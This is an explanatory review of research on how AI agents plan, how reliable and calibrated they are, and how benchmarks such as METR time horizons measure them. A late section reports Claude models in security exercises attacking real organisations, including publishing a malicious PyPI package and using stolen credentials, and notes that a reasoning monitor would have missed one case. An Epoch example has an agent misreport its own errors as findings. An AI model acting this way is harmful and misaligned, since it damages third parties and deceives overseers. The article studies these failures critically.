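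Planning well didn't always lead to the right action. In one game, the agent correctly planned to make an iron pickaxe and collected the iron, then tried to make the pickaxe without a furnace within reach. It never finished Crafter by itself, but with a person writing the plans, it mined a diamond and completed the game after about 20 attempts.

### Planning further ahead instead of more often

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) gives a model a more explicit way to decide when to plan by dividing each turn into three jobs. A "configurator" decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without planning. If a new plan is needed, a planner writes down the current situation, then a series of proposed actions and the situation it predicts after each. An actor then works out the details and acts. One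 language model does all three jobs in its written reasoning.

A plan in the shop might read: "Six customers cannot log in. Try one address on the test copy and expect the login to fail. Then trace that attempt through the code and expect it to stop at the password check." The predictions let the agent notice when its plan is wrong.

The researchers built training examples from the reasoning and actions of DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model marked the turns that needed planning and rewrote the planning in this form. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 10,787 examples, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, data tables and web searches. The reward depended on correctness and format, with no penalty for length.

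Reinforcement learning increased the average planning horizon, the number of steps in a plan, by 22.8 per cent. Planning frequency rose from 84.4 to 86.4 per cent of turns, an increase of 2.0 percentage points, not the 2.0 per cent stated in the paper's abstract. Accuracy rose from 66.6 to 72.8 per cent, and the reasoning grew from 4,925 to 5,414 tokens per attempt.

Deng and colleagues correctly conclude that the model learned to plan further ahead rather than more often. But it already planned on most turns, so the frequency could have risen by at most about 16 points. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3 to 14.9 per cent, but about 70 per cent of turns still had a one-step plan after training. A one-step plan may reach further than it seems, however, because a single step can cover several actions.

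The researchers tested each part of the design by removing it from the training examples, before any reinforcement learning. They ran each version three times on the same 330 questions.

| Training examples | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Without free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
| Without predicted situations | 4,602 | 65.2% |
| Without the option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2% |
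| Without shorter plans for web tasks | 4,829 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning | 3,844 | 65.3% |

Only free-form reasoning made a large difference to accuracy. The other differences were less than 1.5 points, which could easily be chance on 330 questions. The option to skip planning saved about 10 per cent of the tokens, but at this stage the original reasoning, with no added plans, still used fewer tokens than the full design.

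The design had a clearer advantage during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version and an ordinary Qwen3-8B for 400 steps each. The version with the three jobs reached 56.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and used 34 per cent fewer reasoning tokens. Qwen3-8B's reasoning kept getting longer while its accuracy fell after step 200, and 22 per cent of its attempts ran out of context.

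This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the planning model had already learned from examples produced with o4-mini, a stronger model. Another experiment partly addresses this by training the same base model on two sets of examples, both with actions from o4-mini. Training on examples with the three jobs gave scores 1.2 to 3.5 points higher than training on examples with ordinary reasoning. This difference is probably a better estimate of what the structure alone contributes, though the experiment did not include reinforcement learning.

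The study also doesn't show that longer plans caused the rise in accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have improved the model's answers in several ways. Researchers could test the effect of longer plans by limiting the trained model to one-step plans and measuring how much its accuracy drops.

### Should an agent plan on things it has not checked?

A long plan usually depends on guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with this. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, then looks around and extends the plan. An aggressive agent makes assumptions about everything it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails.

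In the first task, the agent has to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building, but it doesn't know how the rooms connect. Some aggressive agents received statistics, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of the buildings. In the second task, the agent moves household objects between rooms and can use common sense about where people keep things. The table gives averages for agents that write their own plans, using three models on the coin task and two on the household task. These agents solved 98 to 100 per cent of the problems under every condition.

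| Task | Plan based on | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Observed facts | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Coin | Assumptions, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Coin | Assumptions, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Household | Observed facts | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Household | Assumptions from common sense | 2.8 | 3.7 |

With statistics, the aggressive strategy saves about 1.8 calls per coin problem and causes 1.5 more failures. It is therefore worthwhile if each failure does harm equivalent to less than about 1.2 calls, not counting the call needed to replan. Without statistics, the limit is about a fifth of a call. Failures do almost no further harm in these simulations because a failed action changes nothing, but this is rarely true when an agent edits a live shop.

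Longer plans are also more likely to fail, because every assumption in them has to be right. Even with statistics, the aggressive agents failed 2.9 times per problem on the longest routes, compared with 0.8 on the shortest.

The models tended to treat likely connections as facts. When Gemini 3 Flash translated the problem into PDDL for a classical planner, it sometimes put a connection back into its description of the building after seeing that it wasn't there. Errors that contradicted known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem when the model had the statistics. The statistics were accurate, since the researchers had calculated them from the test problems. Huang and colleagues expect unreliable statistics to cause more failures but did not test any.

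Two compromises were also tried on the coin task. When the model could choose its own strategy, it behaved almost like the aggressive agent, with 1.4 failures and 2.5 calls per problem. A simple rule in the harness, which made the model start aggressively and become conservative after some failures, led to fewer failures (1.05) but more calls (2.9).

The evidence for the PDDL agents is less clear. On the household task, they solved between 26 and 75 per cent of the problems, and the conservative agents failed more often than the aggressive ones. On the coin task, one conservative agent failed mostly because it did not update its location in the PDDL file, an error unrelated to how far ahead it planned.

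An aggressive agent fixing the shop's login fault might assume that the password check is broken and plan the edit, the tests and the final report at once. On a test copy, a wrong guess wastes a few minutes and the agent can undo the edit. The guess may be a good one if most of the program's past login faults came from the password check. On the live shop, where a wrong edit could lock out more customers, the agent should confirm the cause before it plans the repair.

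The agent can also plan the whole job without guessing the cause, by leaving out the details it doesn't know yet. Paglieri and colleagues note that high-level plans stay useful for longer than detailed ones but give less guidance. If the agent learns that the fault is in the account lookup, the plan "correct the password check" is useless, but it can still follow "find the cause, repair it, check the other pages".

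## How do these properties affect what an agent can do and how reliably?

Capability is what an agent can do, and reliability is how consistently and predictably it does it. If the shop's developer gives the agent the same login fault five times, each time with a fresh copy of the program, and the agent repairs it three times, the agent is capable of the repair but not reliable at it. Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent completes, which mixes capability with reliability.

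### Two agents with the same score

Two agents that each succeed in 60 per cent of their attempts at ten jobs can differ in reliability. A steady agent always completes the same six jobs and fails the other four, while an erratic agent has a 60 per cent chance of completing any job. A developer can give the steady agent its six jobs and do the rest by hand, but the erratic agent might fail at any job. In five attempts at a job, the erratic agent has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once but only an 8 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

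*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for distinguishing such agents. It groups the measures under four headings taken from industries where failures are dangerous, such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, by similar actions and at similar cost | Variation across five attempts at each task |
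| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded requests, failing tools and changed data formats | Success rate under the change, divided by the ordinary success rate (at most 1) |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | One minus the Brier score, with calibration and AUROC reported separately |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do | One minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity |

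The overall score averages the first three rows. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

For the consistency of results, they average this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent's true score is 0.04, but chance would raise its expected score to about 0.23 with only five attempts per task. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

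Some of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of accuracy are not entirely so. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and always reports 95 per cent confidence scores 0.95 for predictability, even if it cannot tell which tasks it will fail. If its chance of success is 95 per cent on every task, it also scores 0.81 for consistency of results. Some improvement in reliability should therefore come automatically as models get better.

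### Reliability from 2024 to 2026

The group, at Princeton University, tested 15 models. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, and the newest are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. The agents attempted GAIA's 165 assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. (Another 24 of τ-bench's airline tasks contained errors. Leaving them out made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong.)

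Success rates rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate, clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude, though Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates the tasks a model completes from those it fails, did not noticeably improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

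The τ-bench results on discrimination are harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues report a general improvement, but for most models, accepting only high-confidence answers gave no higher a success rate than picking answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, small changes in AUROC may be due to chance.

Agents tended to use the same mix of actions in each attempt but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to limits in planning, but part of the gap between the scores for mix and order comes from how they are measured. If the agent in the shop searches, reads, edits and tests in one attempt, and reads, searches, edits and tests in another, the mix of actions matches perfectly but the order scores only 0.5, even though swapping the search and the read does no harm. A better test of planning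 would count only the changes of order that matter, such as testing the repair before making it.

The amount of computing that agents used was also unpredictable, varying widely between attempts at the same GAIA task. However, Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on the harder tasks, which is appropriate.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its behavior varies more. The test setup may also have contributed. They turned off random sampling wherever they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran with their default settings. Comparing an older model without random sampling to a newer one with it would make the newer one look less consistent.

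Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept it for a model that never fails, but point out that no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Their reply is sound for now, but the newest model they tested dates from May 2026, and agents released since then may not fit the pattern.

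### One per cent errors over a hundred steps

Reliability matters more in long tasks because small chances of error accumulate. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, and a single error spoils the result. The agent's chance of completing the job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose the agent divides the job into ten segments of ten steps, checks each segment when it finishes, and repeats the segment once if the check finds a failure. A segment succeeds on the first attempt with probability q = 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent. If the check notices a share d of the failures, the segment's final chance of success is

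q + (1 − q) × d × q,

and the whole job succeeds with that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Arrangement | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|
| No checks | 37% |
| Ten checked segments, every failure noticed | 91% |
| Ten checked segments, half of the failures noticed | 58% |
| Every failure noticed, but the check also rejects a tenth of good segments | 84% |
| Every failure noticed, but a repeated segment succeeds only half the time | 61% |

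All three properties contribute to the second row. The agent needs abstraction to find segments it can check separately, a plan that returns to the start of a failed segment, and discrimination to judge which segments went wrong. Agents have been worst at discrimination, which limits what the other two properties can achieve. Using 20 segments of five steps raises the chance of success from 91 to 95 per cent if the agent notices every failure, but only from 58 to 59 per cent if it misses half. At that miss rate, even checking after every step would give only 60 per cent.

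The checks add little work in this example, because the agent repeats only about one ten-step segment per job. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that there are no false alarms except in the fourth row, and that the agent can always undo a failed segment. It also assumes, except in the last row, that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

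*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives reason to doubt that errors are independent. The study gave models a simple artificial task, along with the plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text got longer, but also because models made more mistakes when the record of their earlier steps contained mistakes. Earlier mistakes affected larger models too, but reasoning before each answer largely removed this effect.

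For an agent that behaves this way, 37 per cent is too optimistic. Retries may also work less well than assumed in the table, because the failed attempt stays in the agent's context. A harness could delete the failed attempt, but then the agent might repeat an approach it had already ruled out. Replacing the full record with a short note of what failed seems a reasonable compromise.

Dependence between steps can also help, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, presumably because some tasks were easy for the model throughout. An agent can also recover from many real errors.

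The checks can also fail together. If the shop's tests use only lowercase addresses, they will miss the capital-letter fault in every segment and on every retry. An independent check, such as logging in with one of the six addresses from the log, is more useful than rerunning the same tests.

### Act or hand over?

When a check leaves some doubt, the agent can stop and hand the job to a person. Suppose a success gains 1 point, a failure loses 1 and handing over scores 0. As in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, acting then gains points on average only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent.

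GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished software repairs an average 73 per cent chance of working, but only 35 per cent worked. Suppose an agent gains one point for a repair that works, loses one for a repair that fails, and scores zero for handing the job over. An agent with these estimates would expect to gain 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 points per repair, but would actually lose 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 on average. It would do better to hand over every job, but it couldn't tell this from its own estimates.

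Correcting the estimate to 35 per cent would stop the losses, but the agent would then take no jobs. To be useful, it also needs discrimination, the ability to tell jobs it is likely to complete from jobs it is likely to fail. Suppose it could tell that half of its jobs have a 60 per cent chance of success and the other half a 10 per cent chance, so that the average is still 35 per cent. By taking the better half and handing over the rest, it would gain 0.10 points per job. The agent may also hand jobs over to another program, and Debnath and colleagues discuss routing planning tasks between planners in this way.

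How confident an agent should be before it acts depends on the stakes. As with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, if a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 3, the agent should act only when it is more than 75 per cent confident of success. If a failure loses 19, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. Handing the task to a person takes that person's time, which lowers the threshold. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar distinction between assistants and autonomous systems. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant to a developer who reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

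### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses task length as a single scale to measure agents' capability and, to a limited extent, their reliability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and agents typically finish several times faster.

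METR has agents attempt over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each, and then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in the model of planning abilities. The 80 per cent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If two models have the same β, the 80 per cent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 per cent horizon for both.

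For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Accumulating errors alone would not produce such a wide gap. An agent that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps and an 80 per cent chance of completing 22, about a third as many. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was less than a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon.

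Differences between tasks explain much of the rest. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. It was closer to an agent that gets the same result each time it tries a task than to one whose results vary between attempts. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length. A developer who knew which tasks it always completes could rely on it for those.

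The estimates have since risen quickly and become less precise. In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the number literally, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks left that the agents couldn't do. Of its 228 tasks, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

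METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

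Two statistical studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily at greater lengths. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon falls within the range where difficulty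 barely changes, so a small gain in ability can add many minutes to it.

The 80 per cent horizon is also weaker evidence about reliability than it looks. METR (2026) notes that it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50 per cent horizon, so the two aren't independent estimates. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower its own 80 per cent horizon, even if it does no worse on short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, which would take many more short tasks to estimate, but expects it to follow a similar trend because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are similar. That similarity is only modest support, since the same curve produces both horizons.

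None of these figures shows how much of an agent's progress comes from planning. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and such work surely requires an agent to revise its plans. But an agent can also fail a 12-hour task because it lacks some knowledge, loses track of its notes, or makes one careless error in a good plan. METR also chooses a suitable harness for each model, so a longer horizon may partly reflect better software around the model. To isolate planning, researchers could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without an expert's plan. A much longer horizon with the plan would show that weak planning had been holding the agent back. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* supplied the plan and still found failures on long tasks, so execution matters too.

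### What goes wrong in real work?

Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on tasks its staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such a result still counts as failing the task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The agents did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

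In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token limit too low, and 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

This looks most like a failure of rule inference. The models could have failed to answer because they lacked the ability or because they ran out of tokens, and the agent settled on one explanation without testing the other. A few runs with a higher token limit would have shown which was right. The agent may not have checked because it was overconfident, but Hong and colleagues don't report any stated confidence, so we can't tell from this case whether it was miscalibrated.

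Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better work by people.

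Several weaknesses could cause an agent to rely on its first attempt. It may not have considered alternatives, which would be a planning failure. It may have stopped too soon on a hard task, which would be poor effort allocation. It may also have believed the work was already good. Training that rewards only the final result could produce the same habit without any of these weaknesses.

The agent's preference for its own output is more direct evidence of weak discrimination, since it ranked worse work above better. It may still have recognised good work in general, though, and not shared Epoch's taste in research. Not every model prefers its own work. In the earlier experiment on code repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex did, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's repairs above its own.

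To separate some of these explanations, researchers could have an agent write five versions of a research plan, then have the agent and a person each choose the best one. If the person's choice is much better than the agent's, the agent can write a better plan but can't recognise it. If all five versions are equally poor, the agent lacks the skill to write a good plan, and better judgement won't help.

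### Agents that explained away the evidence

The most serious cases come from Anthropic's own testing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In these exercises, an agent has to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours.

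Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email address, but registering one required a phone number, which it tried and failed to buy. It then opened an account with a free email provider that PyPI, the public library of Python software, had not blocked, and published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

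The model planned impressively, pursuing one goal for hours and finding another route when the first one closed. It may have gone wrong because it was poorly calibrated, meaning that it was too sure the internet was simulated.

Anthropic's evidence only partly supports that. When its researchers showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the run's history, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The original model had the same information, but during the long run it interpreted it in a way that let the task continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. But the researchers also edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then restarted the model from that point. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

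A more accurate estimate would therefore not have been enough on its own. Even a 20 per cent chance that the systems were real and belonged to strangers should have been ample reason to stop, but the model's decision also depends on how much weight it gives to the harm. Calibration covers only the probability. Giving too little weight to the harm is what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Four incidents are also too few to show miscalibration in the strict sense.

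Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The model hardly ever tested this assumption. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was on a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped its attack at once. Anthropic then restarted it from points in the same run, and in most of the new attempts it continued the attack. The repeated runs show that the model's decision to stop was unreliable, which the single run could not show. The Princeton group's consistency measure captures this sort of variation between runs.

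In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real systems because they believed them to be part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring system, which reads that reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

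These events are rare and come from an unusual setting, in which the agents were instructed to carry out an attack and ran without the safeguards of the released products. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

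### Do the properties improve together?

The evidence so far suggests that these properties don't improve together, or at least not at the same rate. In the Princeton tests, calibration improved while discrimination on GAIA did not, and the agents solved more tasks without becoming much more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on benchmarks but very differently on Epoch's work. Training probably explains much of this. Reinforcement learning improves whatever it rewards, and a program can check a finished repair more easily than it can check whether a research question was well chosen. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, but it claimed near-certainty about everything.

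Uneven progress across these properties can be dangerous, because an agent that plans better can take on larger jobs and change more before anyone notices a mistake. The agent in the hand-over example fails 65 per cent of the time. A better planner that does longer jobs might gain 5 points for each success and lose 20 for each failure. It estimates that it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but its actual success rate is 75 per cent.

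| | Weaker agent | Better planner |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 75% |
| Overestimate | 38 points | 15 points |
| Expects per job | +0.46 | +2.50 |
| Gets per job | −0.30 | −1.25 |

The better planner fails less often and is less overconfident, yet it loses four times as much per job. With these stakes, it should act only when its chance of success is above 80 per cent, so overestimating that chance by 15 points is enough to make it act when it shouldn't.

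These numbers are invented, and a good plan can also make failures less harmful. If the agent first backs up the shop's database, so that a failure loses only 5 points, it gains 2.50 points per job with the same overconfidence. The real evidence is also mixed. Mythos 5's skill at planning made its misjudgement far more harmful than a weaker agent's would have been, since a model that gave up when it couldn't buy a phone number would never have reached PyPI. On the airline tasks, however, the most capable model from each company also broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. None of these studies varied planning and calibration separately while measuring how much harm failures caused, so it is still unknown how often better planning makes failures worse.
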